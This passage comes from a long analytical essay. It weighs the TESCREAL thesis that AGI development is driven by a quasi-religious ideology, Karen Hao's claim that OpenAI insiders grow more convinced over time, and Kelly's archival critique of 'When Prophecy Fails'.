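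These connections are well documented, but only a few hundred people took superhuman machines seriously in the 1990s, and a group that small would have had overlapping members and donors whatever its members believed. Legg's job with Goertzel, for example, does not show that Legg is a cosmist.

The paper's most contentious claim, stated in the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, is that the pursuit of AGI can be traced to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres describe transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals would choose to enhance themselves, whereas the first wave tried to control who had children. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They also cite a 1996 email to the extropians' list in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised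 in 2023 and repudiated the email, though Torres objects that he never withdrew the claim about intelligence. A guide to the paper by Globaia adds that Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a scoring system that took points off people with an average IQ.

This is good evidence that some leading figures have ranked people by intelligence in ways that deserve criticism, but weaker evidence about why anyone builds AGI. DAIR's reading list includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, but a statistician who tests vaccines today need not share the eugenicists' aims. Descent from eugenics also doesn't make a belief religious.

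The argument from shared hopes is more relevant to religion. Torres thinks that nearly everyone in the bundle looks forward to abundance, immortality and a civilisation of trillions among the stars, and sees AGI as the way to get there. On this account, that hope explains why companies pursue a machine that nobody has properly specified and that, Gebru and Torres argue, nobody can therefore test for safety. According to the Truthdig article, Microsoft and Google do want profits, but the ideology is "no less integral". In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres goes further and claims that the race to AGI began to fulfil a "cosmic mission".

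According to Torres, the astrophysicist Adam Becker reached a similar view before he came across Torres and Gebru's work. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes an "ideology of technological salvation" in Silicon Valley. Becker's agreement makes it less likely that Torres and Gebru invented the pattern, although he had read many of the same authors and disliked them as much. Farrell's (2025) review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, compares believers in AGI to the Calvinists in Max Weber's sociology, whose fear of damnation made them work hard and so helped create the capital that modern industry needed. Farrell suggests that hopes of eternal life may have led people to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked like a bad investment, but then adds, "Perhaps not."

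Weber also thought that capitalism, once established, no longer needed its religious motive. The same could be true of AGI. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build it when there was little money in it, so their beliefs probably mattered a great deal. By the time Microsoft and Google were spending billions, ordinary commercial motives could have kept the race going.

### From ideology to religion

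Torres argues that the religion began when some twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion had given people and invented a replacement. That fits More, who offered extropianism as such a replacement. It fits the effective altruists less well, since they began by asking which charities save the most lives.

Torres then matches the new beliefs to Christian ones. Uploading and life extension are supposed to bring immortality, and technology is supposed to abolish suffering and build "a heaven in the literal heavens". Cryonics offers a hope of resurrection, and Bostrom has signed up for it with Alcor. The singularity resembles the Rapture, AGI is a god that people make for themselves, and an AI catastrophe resembles the Last Judgement.

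Geraci had already drawn most of these parallels. Judgement is an addition, and it fits badly. In the Book of Revelation, the judge separates the righteous from the wicked, whereas Yudkowsky expects a badly designed superintelligence to kill everyone regardless of how they had lived, including the people who tried to stop it.

Torres grew up in an evangelical family, lost their faith and took up transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s they wrote about the future alongside some of the movement's best-known thinkers, and they later worked as a longtermist. They now call themself an "ardent apostate". This is direct evidence that belief in a technological future can fill the role that religion once played in someone's life. But Torres had just lost a religion, and people who never had one may not have been looking for a substitute.

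Scholars of new religions have long disagreed about how far to trust former members, who know a group from the inside but often have reasons to condemn it. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres acknowledges having been "a bit oblivious" to racism and other prejudice in the community and finding it only when they looked for it while researching the paper. Torres's account of those attitudes therefore comes mostly from later research, though they describe what transhumanism meant to them from memory.

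Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues in *Tech Agnostic* (2024) that technology has become the most powerful religion of our time. He told Religion News Service that the quarrels among the AI camps resemble skirmishes between "sects or denominations". He said each camp wants to convert everyone else and is so confident in its view of AI that it thinks the view "justifies almost anything".

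Epstein attributes the resemblance to human nature, arguing that people fear death and a future they can't control, and that religions evolved as ways to cope with that fear. Technologists who reject religion still have the fear, so they fall back on the same patterns. Unlike Geraci's account, this one doesn't require anyone to have borrowed from Christianity. But since people everywhere fear death, it predicts religious patterns everywhere, and so can't explain why engineers who expect AGI should be more religious than engineers who design bridges.

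Epstein anticipates the objection that people who talk about AI gods are joking, and answers it by citing Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who told him that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. Cannon is clearly sincere, but he already belongs to a church. Epstein's other main example is Roko's basilisk, which he thinks has a larger and more influential community of believers than Levandowski's church. It is an odd example of a creed, since most of the LessWrong readers surveyed in 2016 rejected the argument.

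### Effective accelerationism

A new camp formed while Gebru and Torres were writing. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name makes fun of effective altruism, favours building AI as fast as possible with little regulation. Its slogan was "let it rip". Its best-known proponent is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos. An early e/acc website included the line "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." The founders argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life that capture more and more energy, and they spoke of following the "will of the universe". This idea resembles a doctrine of providence and is closer to religion than most of what effective altruists have written. But the movement was active mainly on social media, where its members mixed arguments with jokes, so the slogans are weak evidence of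 how many people believed them.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expressed the same mood at greater length in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. Many of its sentences begin "We believe", and it closes with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos. Andreessen names "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he opposes. He argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

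Andreessen obviously wrote his manifesto as a creed, but he also wrote in it that "we are not Utopians" and that he took people as they are. His firm invests in AI companies, so he had good commercial reasons to oppose regulation. The manifesto is evidence of his fervour and his taste for religious language, and he now calls people like Yudkowsky an "apocalypse cult". It does not show whether he expects anything like the end of the world.

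### One faith or a dispute about facts?

E/acc has no letter in the acronym, but Torres counts it as part of the bundle. Torres has given several accounts of how its supporters differ from "doomers", a common name for people who expect AI to cause extinction. In the conversation with Gebru, Torres said the two sides differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Torres told Religion News Service that the two sides differ over timing, because many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is. Torres writes in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a reply to critics, that the only significant difference between Yudkowsky and Verdon is that Yudkowsky wants superintelligence to adopt human values.

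The first two are mostly disagreements about facts, and the third is about what is worth wanting. None of them rules out a shared vision of the future. Yudkowsky wants superintelligence eventually, and he has said he would accept the loss of humanity if that were the only way to create godlike minds that care about one another and enjoy life. Torres concludes that he and Verdon are both "pro-extinctionist".

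Ozy Brennan, the rationalist writer who investigated the community's abusive groups, thinks this is the opposite of Yudkowsky's view and calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". The argument depends on the old philosophical question of whether a person survives when a computer takes over the pattern of their mind. If they do, as Moravec believed, then everybody in a world of uploaded people has lived, but if the upload is only a copy, everybody has died. Torres and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about every physical event and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct.

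Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes part of the thesis. Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other because both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI is one of the technologies that matter most, and that our descendants can and should settle the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Naming these shared assumptions helps outsiders follow the conversation.

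But Brennan says that Torres rarely distinguishes between people who share a creed and people who share only the premises of a debate. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan also told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or take apart the asteroid belt to build a home for immortal beings. Truthdig quotes Andreessen predicting that AI will help to cure all diseases and achieve interstellar travel, so he is less moderate than Brennan's comparison suggests. Still, expecting faster progress under human control is different from expecting humans to lose control within a decade.

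Torres dismisses such differences as the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of similar people to exaggerate what divides them. Torres imagines a map of ideologies six feet wide, on which the seven movements form a single cluster and Gebru and Torres stand more than five feet away. How small the differences look depends on the map's purpose. A historian of ideas might well put Yudkowsky next to Verdon, but a legislator deciding whether to ban the training of larger models would have to put them at opposite ends.

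The camps' shared parties and friends may be better evidence of a shared religion than their shared ideas are. Brennan describes parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct, and jokes that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. This supports Epstein's comparison with denominations. It does not make the camps one religion in Durkheim's sense, because people so suspicious of each other hardly form a single moral community.

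### The rest of the critics' case

Brennan belongs to the community under attack and published the article in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but the article's main arguments don't depend on either fact. Torres's evidence that the bundle is dangerous consists largely of thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's claim that torturing one person for fifty years is better than putting a speck of dust in each of an unimaginable number of eyes. Moral philosophers routinely discuss such repugnant cases to find out where their principles fail. Brennan finds little sign that anyone has acted on the worst conclusions. Longtermist philosophers mostly treat it as a problem when a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else, and some are looking for a way to avoid that result.

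People who work on AI risk don't usually rely on tiny probabilities either. They tend to think AGI is likely within decades and quite likely to go badly. Anyone who believed that would want to work on it for the sake of people already alive, without counting simulated descendants. Brennan therefore thinks the real dispute with Torres is factual, because people who expect AI to threaten everyone within thirty years will put it first, and those who don't will worry more about climate change. This is persuasive about priorities, but Torres fears what people might do when the stakes look infinite, and good behaviour so far is only partly reassuring. Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on philosophical conclusions at all, and that the danger comes from this.

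Brennan is not troubled by the charge of religion. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and if working together for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". Brennan reads Torres as having a utopia too, one with lower birth rates and an end to economic growth. Torres also predicts that any attempt to carry out the TESCREAL programme will end in human extinction. This forecast is as bleak as Yudkowsky's and about as confident, so a critic who treats such forecasts as a sign of religion would have to apply the label to Torres as well.

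The philosopher Seth Lazar, who works on the ethics of AI, told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. He thinks few scholars have engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres attack their critics on social media. Torres answered that the framework is new, that more and more people are using it, and that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Torres also sees good reason to be upset, considering the movement dangerous and often racist. This reply does not answer Lazar's point about omitted history.

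AI researchers wanted something very like AGI decades before the extropians existed. In 1955, John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. Torres could fairly reply that the present race began at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Torres challenges Lazar to explain it without mentioning all seven ideologies. But a historian can mention Goertzel's part in spreading the term AGI without supposing that cosmism persuaded anybody. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

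James Hughes, the transhumanist who had compared his movement to millennial religion, wrote with Eli Sennesh in 2023 that the TESCREAL label was a conspiracy theory that lumped together incompatible philosophies. Torres replies that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before the thesis had been published and judged it from a few social media posts. Calling it a conspiracy theory is also too strong, since people can share ideas and donors openly without plotting anything.

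### What would count against the thesis

Torres has changed the test for who counts as a TESCREAList. In 2023 it was anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements, which would include an effective altruist who reads LessWrong, gives to malaria charities and finds uploading absurd. In the later reply, members must also believe that we ought to create posthumans, and Torres says that some effective altruists don't count, though Gebru may see it differently. The new test is fairer to people who reject parts of the bundle, but it makes the claim that all TESCREALists hope for a posthuman future true by definition. We still don't know how many of the people building AGI have that hope.

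Torres claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley holds these beliefs, and that transhumanism is so common there that many people don't bother to use the word. By that reasoning, people who never mention transhumanism count as agreeing with it. One LessWrong reader guessed instead that fewer than a fifth of technology workers are transhumanists in Torres's sense. Neither offered a survey. Brennan points out that many people who work on AI have never heard of these movements, and Globaia acknowledges in its guide to the paper that many are unaware of how close they are to them. The thesis could still hold for founders and funders alone, but then it wouldn't describe what the industry as a whole believes.

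People with no known tie to the bundle also hold some of its supposed beliefs. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, but so did the cryptographer Martin Hellman and two Chinese scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng. A signature doesn't show how someone came to a view, and Zhang may have read Bostrom, but people can fear extinction from AI without wanting to live forever in a computer.

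China is the harder case for a theory of what drives the race. Liang Wenfeng founded the AI company DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund and has said since 2023 that its goal is AGI. No published evidence connects him to the extropians or their successors. Chinese companies may have taken the goal from DeepMind and OpenAI, in which case the bundle would help explain why they entered the race. It would explain much less about why they stay, since profit and rivalry with the United States are reason enough.

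## From 2025: the claim that insiders' conviction grows with time

Gebru and Torres trace belief in AGI to movements that people joined before they worked on AI. Karen Hao, whose reporting is the source of the best-known scenes from inside OpenAI, thinks much of the belief develops on the job. In a Mashable interview, *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (19 May 2025), published the day before her book *Empire of AI*, she described some people she had talked with over several years. She noticed that their language, and how they thought about their work, "fundamentally evolves", and that they used "more and more religious language" as they were drawn further in.

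She compared this to Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. In her telling, Lady Jessica builds a myth around her son, Paul Atreides, to make him powerful. People who hear the myth believe it because they don't know that anyone constructed it, and eventually Paul believes it too. But in the novel Paul really can see the future, which complicates the comparison, since a story that somebody spreads for their own advantage may still be true.

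Hao made a stronger claim in an interview with Big Think later that year, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. She said she had followed some people at OpenAI for years and that "their beliefs have dramatically shifted since they first joined". Her Mashable remark was mostly about fervour rather than belief. But Hao did not say which beliefs had shifted or how far. For example, an engineer might now expect AGI fifteen years sooner, or might expect it at the same time as before but be more hopeful about what would follow.

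When Hao began the book, she thought that talk of utopia and extinction was just rhetoric. Then one person told her that once they reached AGI it would be "game over" and the world would be perfect. Others' voices trembled as they described AI killing them and everyone they loved. Since she started out sceptical, her judgement that these people were sincere deserves some weight, but it doesn't show whether their conviction had grown since they joined.

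### The interviews behind the claim

In the Diary of a CEO podcast episode *We Are Being Gaslit By AI Companies*, Hao said she conducted over 300 interviews for the book with over 250 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) adds that about 40 others came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI, and that Hao also drew on correspondence and documents.

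The most useful figure for testing Hao's claim comes from the host of Downstream's *AI Industry and Society Impact*, who said Hao did 150 interviews with 90 people from OpenAI, so 60 were repeat interviews. Hao could have spoken to 60 people twice, or to a dozen people six times each. She has not said how many people she interviewed more than once, how far apart the interviews were, or how many of these people had changed.

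She did not use fixed questions either. Reporters choose questions to suit the story, so someone may sound more religious in 2024 than in 2019 because the later questions were about AGI and the earlier ones about Microsoft. The interviewer's wording matters too. Mashable's interviewer brought up "religious belief", and Hao said she was glad of the phrase but couldn't remember whether she had used it in the book.

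Hao makes an informal comparison with Facebook, which she used to cover. In *A Conversation with Karen Hao*, she told Arjomand that Facebook employees knew they were working for a business, while many at OpenAI felt they were pursuing something purer. This compares the two workforces' attitudes, not how those attitudes changed over time. People at any company may come to talk more like its mission statement the longer they stay, and testing that would require repeated interviews at Facebook as well.

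OpenAI refused to talk to Hao for three years after her 2020 profile. It then spent almost six months discussing whether to take part in her book before declining, and Altman never gave her an interview for it. Hao had told the company that she would bring a critical perspective. Her sources were therefore people who were willing to talk to a known critic without their employer's support. Some may have been unusually troubled by OpenAI, while others may have talked to her because they knew her, since she had been at university with some of its executives.

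Hao's own view of AGI also affects how she interprets what people tell her. In the book's prologue, which appears in *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she calls AGI "largely rhetorical", an excuse for OpenAI to seek more wealth and power. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, she said she calls the belief quasi-religious because there is "no scientific evidence that we can actually develop AGI". Someone who thinks this will conclude that anyone who becomes surer of AGI is losing touch with the evidence. Yet by the autumn of 2026, people were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived, so an engineer who became surer of it between 2019 and 2025 may have been reading the evidence well.

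### An engineer's year at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the software company Segment, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later. His *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) describes a secretive and very ambitious software company where everyone communicated on Slack and measured success in paying subscribers. He spent his last months there launching Codex, an AI agent that writes code, which his team built in seven weeks by working most nights until eleven or midnight. He took the goal of AGI seriously and found the company more serious than outsiders might expect. But he mentions no rituals, and most of the safety work he saw dealt with things like hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, while fewer people worked on the risk of an intelligence explosion.

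He did notice that longer-serving staff were more likely to see OpenAI as a research laboratory or a "non-profit for good". Hao similarly told Arjomand that, in her experience, people who joined when OpenAI was still a nonprofit feel its mission more strongly, while recent recruits think they have joined a fast-growing start-up.

This pattern could arise without anyone's beliefs growing stronger. OpenAI at first attracted people who already believed in AGI, while someone who moved from Meta in 2025 may have wanted an interesting job at a famous company. A visitor who found the veterans the most fervent might conclude that fervour grows with service, even though the veterans were fervent when they joined.

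French-Owen saw one part of OpenAI for one year, and he left on good enough terms to say he might go back. He doesn't contradict Hao, because he didn't follow anyone for long enough to see them change. But he shows how much an impression of OpenAI depends on the observer's role. "There's no single OpenAI experience," he wrote. A reporter who asks people about the future of humanity will hear more about it than an engineer fixing the build.

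### Seeing the results first

If Hao is right that some people became more convinced, they may have seen good evidence before the public did. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff knew what the model could do about seven months before outsiders did.

Two such experiences can turn a doubter into a believer by ordinary reasoning. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees a model do something that is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she should multiply her odds by three, which makes them 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. A second, independent result of the same strength makes them 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. A reporter who met her before the first result and again after the second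 could truthfully say that her beliefs had shifted dramatically.

The calculation depends on the factor of three, and Hao explains well why people would disagree about it. She told Mashable that outsiders see progress in writing code as progress at one task. Many people in AI think that everything is computable given enough data, so they see a leap in coding as a sign that AI will one day master everything. Someone who thinks that coding progress is equally likely whether or not AGI is near should multiply the odds by one and stay at 20 per cent. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same demonstration and reach very different estimates.

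If insiders are learning from results, their confidence should rise soon after they see something impressive, and outsiders' confidence should catch up when the company releases it. Insiders' confidence should also fall when results disappoint, and if it never does, they are not following the evidence. Suppose an impressive result had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if AGI was near and a 20 per cent chance if it wasn't. If the result doesn't appear, that outcome was half as likely if AGI is near (40 per cent against 80), so the researcher who began at 20 per cent should drop to 11.

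Hao thinks that OpenAI's staff failed a test of this kind. She told Big Think that the public's growing scepticism after GPT-5 might have been expected to shake some developers, "yet they've only doubled down". But the staff had used GPT-5 before anyone else, so they could learn little about the technology from its public reception. A few weeks before the release, OpenAI had announced that a different, unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People who had worked with that model had good reason to care less about the reviews of GPT-5.

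Hao also said that the disappointment had made them "more impervious to critiques". Her own experience partly contradicts this. She told Arjomand that after the book came out, a number of people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry contacted her to say they found its argument hard to answer.

### Colleagues, shares and trust

Hao's own explanation is that insiders live in "echo chambers". Everyone they speak to day to day is fervent, and many are brilliant, so "of course you're going to get sucked into the mythology".

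It is reasonable to take clever colleagues seriously, because they may know something. But people risk counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the researcher in the example saw only one impressive result, which should bring her estimate to 43 per cent. If a colleague is then enthusiastic about the same result and she treats his enthusiasm as further evidence, she will end up at 69 per cent. In an office where everyone is discussing one demonstration, she could make this mistake several times in a week.

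If colleagues are the cause, people's views should move towards those of the people they work with. A believer who moves to a sceptical team should become less convinced, and so should one who leaves for a university. French-Owen says that OpenAI's research, product and sales teams work on very different time horizons, so people who transfer between them would be worth studying. But researchers also tend to see new results first, which would make it hard to separate the influence of their colleagues from what they learn from those results.

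Money gives people another reason to believe. OpenAI was worth $157 billion when Hao finished writing in January 2025, and by the time she spoke to Arjomand, investors were discussing a valuation of $500 billion. An employee whose savings are mostly in OpenAI shares would like AGI to be near and to belong to OpenAI. If this wish affects what employees believe, their conviction should grow as their shares gain value and weaken after they sell. Money explains hope about AGI better than fear of it, because employees don't gain financially from believing that their employer's product will kill their family. Hao argues that fear of AI also serves the companies by making the technology seem all-powerful. That would explain why a company tolerates its employees' fear but not what causes it.

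People may also have become more willing to voice beliefs they already held. In 2019, a researcher who told a reporter that AGI was coming risked sounding like a crank. Five years later the term was in common use, and the same researcher might also have trusted Hao more. If so, private messages from 2019 should already express the later beliefs, and a stranger who interviewed the researcher today should get more guarded answers than Hao does.

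Hao told Diary of a CEO that Ilya Sutskever, who led the "Feel the AGI!" chants and talked of a bunker, has thought of the brain as a giant statistical model throughout his research career. In his view, a large enough artificial model will therefore match and then exceed human intelligence. If Hao is right, Sutskever's language may have become more dramatic while his conviction stayed much the same.

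### Who leaves

A workforce can also become more convinced that AGI is near even if nobody's view changes. Suppose 40 per cent of a company's 1,000 staff are convinced. Each year 10 per cent of the convinced and 30 per cent of the doubters leave, and nobody joins or changes their mind.

| | Convinced | Doubters | Share convinced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| After one year | 360 | 420 | 46% |
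| After two years | 324 | 294 | 52% |
| After three years | 292 | 206 | 59% |

Hiring slows this increase but does not stop it. If the company replaces everyone who leaves, and 40 per cent of the recruits are convinced, then 52 per cent of all staff are convinced after three years. Among those who have been there from the start, the share is still 59 per cent, so a survey on a single day would show that veterans are more likely to be convinced than newcomers.

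Hao told Masters of Scale, in *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, that some women leave the field because they disagree with the pursuit of AGI, and that several friends of hers who research AI stayed out of industry partly for that reason. But conviction also makes people leave. The founders of Anthropic, and Jan Leike in 2024, left OpenAI because they took the dangers of AI so seriously. If we swap the leaving rates in the example, the convinced share falls from 40 to 24 per cent in three years. Nobody has published data on departures from OpenAI by belief, so we don't know whether turnover has raised or lowered the average level of conviction there.

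The example, in which 22 per cent of staff leave in the first year, probably also overstates departures. French-Owen writes that OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people when he joined and over 3,000 a year later, when he was in the top 30 per cent by length of service. Roughly 900 people had therefore been there longer than he had, so perhaps a tenth of those who were there when he arrived had left, though his figures are too round for this to be more than a guess. About two-thirds of the staff were new, so recruitment would have changed OpenAI's atmosphere far more than departures did.

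Hao says she followed particular people, which rules out turnover, the simplest alternative explanation, provided that she remembers their earlier views correctly. If she spoke to the same engineer in 2019 and 2024 and found him surer the second time, the departure of his doubting colleagues would not explain the change, unless he became surer because he no longer heard from them.

But turnover can affect which people a reporter can follow. Suppose that over five years, 20 of 100 engineers become more convinced, 20 become less convinced and 60 stay the same. The 20 who became less convinced then leave. A reporter who follows only those still at the company will find 20 people who became more convinced and nobody who became less convinced. Those 20 did change, but the original 100 are no more convinced on average than they were. Hao also interviewed former employees, but she has not said whether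 any of them had lost their belief in AGI.

### The flood of December 1954

Hao's remark that developers "doubled down" after GPT-5 follows a well-known pattern in psychology, in which believers whose prediction fails come to believe more strongly. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which supposedly makes people defend the failed belief. The classic case comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

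Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials wrote messages through her hand. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would pick up her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at what is now Michigan State University, and his wife, Lillian. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. On the night of 20 December, they waited with the others, who had removed all metal from their clothes and practised a password, "I left my hat at home".

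No saucer came, and early the next morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The members had been turning most journalists away, but now they called the newspapers themselves. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that the committed members had kept their faith after the failure and now wanted to win converts.

They had predicted this result under five conditions. The believer must be deeply convinced, must have done something for the belief that is hard to undo, and must have the support of other believers. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believer must recognise that events have refuted it. Admitting the mistake is then so painful that believers seek reassurance by persuading other people. The researchers suggested that this could explain the Millerites, who expected Christ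 to return in 1844, and even the spread of early Christianity.

Many AI insiders meet the conditions about conviction, commitment and support. But believers in AGI have never had an agreed date like 21 December 1954, after which everyone could see that the prediction had failed. OpenAI had not presented GPT-5 as AGI, so disappointment with it did not refute any belief the staff were committed to. Even if Festinger was right about Martin's followers, his theory does not predict how OpenAI's staff would react.

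### Evaporative cooling

Yudkowsky proposed a different mechanism in "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", one of his December 2007 essays warning his own community about cultishness. He accepted that groups often become more fanatical after a prophecy fails or a leader disgraces himself, but he doubted that this required individuals to become more fanatical.

He took the analogy from physics. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky pointed out that one of Martin's followers had walked out as soon as the saucer failed to arrive. He thought the person most likely to do that would be someone relatively sceptical, who until then had moderated the others. After the sceptics leave, the group's average belief is stronger, and the very fanatical argue only with the slightly less fanatical. Those who remain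 may then push one another further.

The first part of this explanation is the arithmetic of the 1,000 staff, with a shock that makes the doubters leave all at once. The second is the influence of colleagues. Yudkowsky advised groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified, because when they go, the next most moderate person becomes the oddball. This advice is sensible regardless of what happened in the flying saucer group. But Yudkowsky was trying to explain why groups often emerge stronger from a failed prophecy, and he took the claim that they do largely from the same research tradition as Festinger's book.

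### What Kelly found in the archive

A recently unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan contains the observers' notes, telephone logs and transcripts. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared these with the book and with 1950s UFO magazines, and concluded that the book's central claims are false.

The claim that recruiting increased after the predicted flood date depends on there having been little before it, but Kelly found a good deal. Martin said that an extraterrestrial told her in May 1954 to "spread the news, tell the story". Laughead sent warnings to editors. The authors wrote that apparently nobody had published the first one, but a UFO magazine printed it that September. The observers' notes describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to win over some teenage boys before the flood was due.

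*When Prophecy Fails* also classifies similar events differently. In early December, a man came to Martin's door to sell cemetery plots, and she spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book treats this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, she lectured a visiting air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book uses this to illustrate the group's new enthusiasm for winning converts. By then the saucers had missed an earlier appointment, but the predicted flood was still three days away.

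Kelly's most damaging evidence concerns Riecken, one of the researchers. On the night the prophecy failed, the two most striking expressions of renewed faith came in response to him. Martin's followers called him Brother Henry, and she had told him that he was God's favourite son. That night he mocked her first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said that he was struggling with doubt and asked for help. Laughead answered with a speech about everything he had given up, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

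Other observers interfered too. One of them, Liz Williams, claimed to have dreamed of a mysterious man who saved her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of such people as independent confirmation that her own messages were real. Williams also faked messages from extraterrestrials for a member she disliked.

The group soon fell apart. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She later taught for decades under the name Sister Thedra. The 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy.

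Researchers who looked for Festinger's effect in other groups mostly failed to find it. Kelly cites Hardyck and Braden, who studied a Pentecostal group in 1962 and saw no surge in recruiting. Kelly also cites Balch and colleagues, who found in 1983 that a failed prediction had shrunk a Baha'i group and weakened its members' conviction. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment.

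### Objections to Kelly

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief in *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly had raised real ethical problems but focused too narrowly on recruiting. He thought Kelly should have paid more attention to the fact that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the flood failed to arrive. He also thought the flaws in one study do less harm to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly supposes. Psychologists have tested that idea in many laboratory experiments that do not depend on the study of Martin's group.

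Kelly answers the first objection by noting that Festinger and his colleagues did not expect the Millerites to give up Christianity in 1844, only the belief that Christ would return that year. By the same standard, Martin's continuing belief in extraterrestrials doesn't count as a refuted belief that survived. The reply is fair to the book, but it leaves out that people gave up the date and kept the worldview that had produced it, which may be the most interesting thing about the case.

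Kelly also calls Martin's remark about not expecting a physical pick-up a recantation, but it sounds more like an excuse. Laughead told the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which reinterprets the prophecy so that it did not quite fail. Dissonance theory predicts such remarks. Kelly writes that the psychologists knew their claims were false, but the notes he quotes are better evidence that they interfered than that they lied. If they badly wanted their theory to be true, they could honestly have seen what they hoped to see in those events.

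### What is left of the idea

*When Prophecy Fails* can no longer support the claim that people generally believe more strongly after a prediction fails. The believers in that case held on for a few days, with encouragement from a psychologist, and then drifted away from the prophecy. The claim that AI insiders become surer after a disappointment would need its own evidence.

Kelly has also questioned the more modest claim that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies. In a separate review, he argues that scholars mostly studied groups that had survived, since those that collapsed left fewer traces. A reporter who follows only the people who stay in a group makes the same mistake. One influential article from 1985 listed five cases of survival. According to Kelly, two of those groups had fallen apart at once, a third had lost many of its members, and nobody can establish what happened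 to a fourth.

Yudkowsky's mechanism holds up better than the fact he used it to explain. If doubters leave a group faster than believers, those who remain will be more convinced on average, regardless of what happened in 1954. But the believers may eventually leave too, as they did in Martin's group, where no committed core remained to preach that the flood had been cancelled.

Martin dropped the date and went on receiving messages. This retreat from a specific prediction to a vaguer one seems a better guide to how people might behave if AGI is late. Someone who expected AGI by 2027 might say in 2028 that the date was never the point. That would be a reason to trust their dates less, but it would not mean that their conviction had grown.

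### A study that could decide

Most surveys of AI researchers sample different people each time, so they can show changes in the field's overall views but not in any individual's. To test Hao's claim, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions over several years.

Researchers should first survey people who have accepted a job at an AI company but not yet started. Every six months, the researchers would ask them for the probability that AI will be able to do a fixed list of tasks by a fixed year. A list is necessary because people change what they mean by AGI. Some questions should cover the next twelve months, so that the researchers can check whether those who became more confident also became more accurate. To measure fervour separately, the researchers could record a short conversation each time and give the transcripts to readers who don't know the speaker or the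 year.

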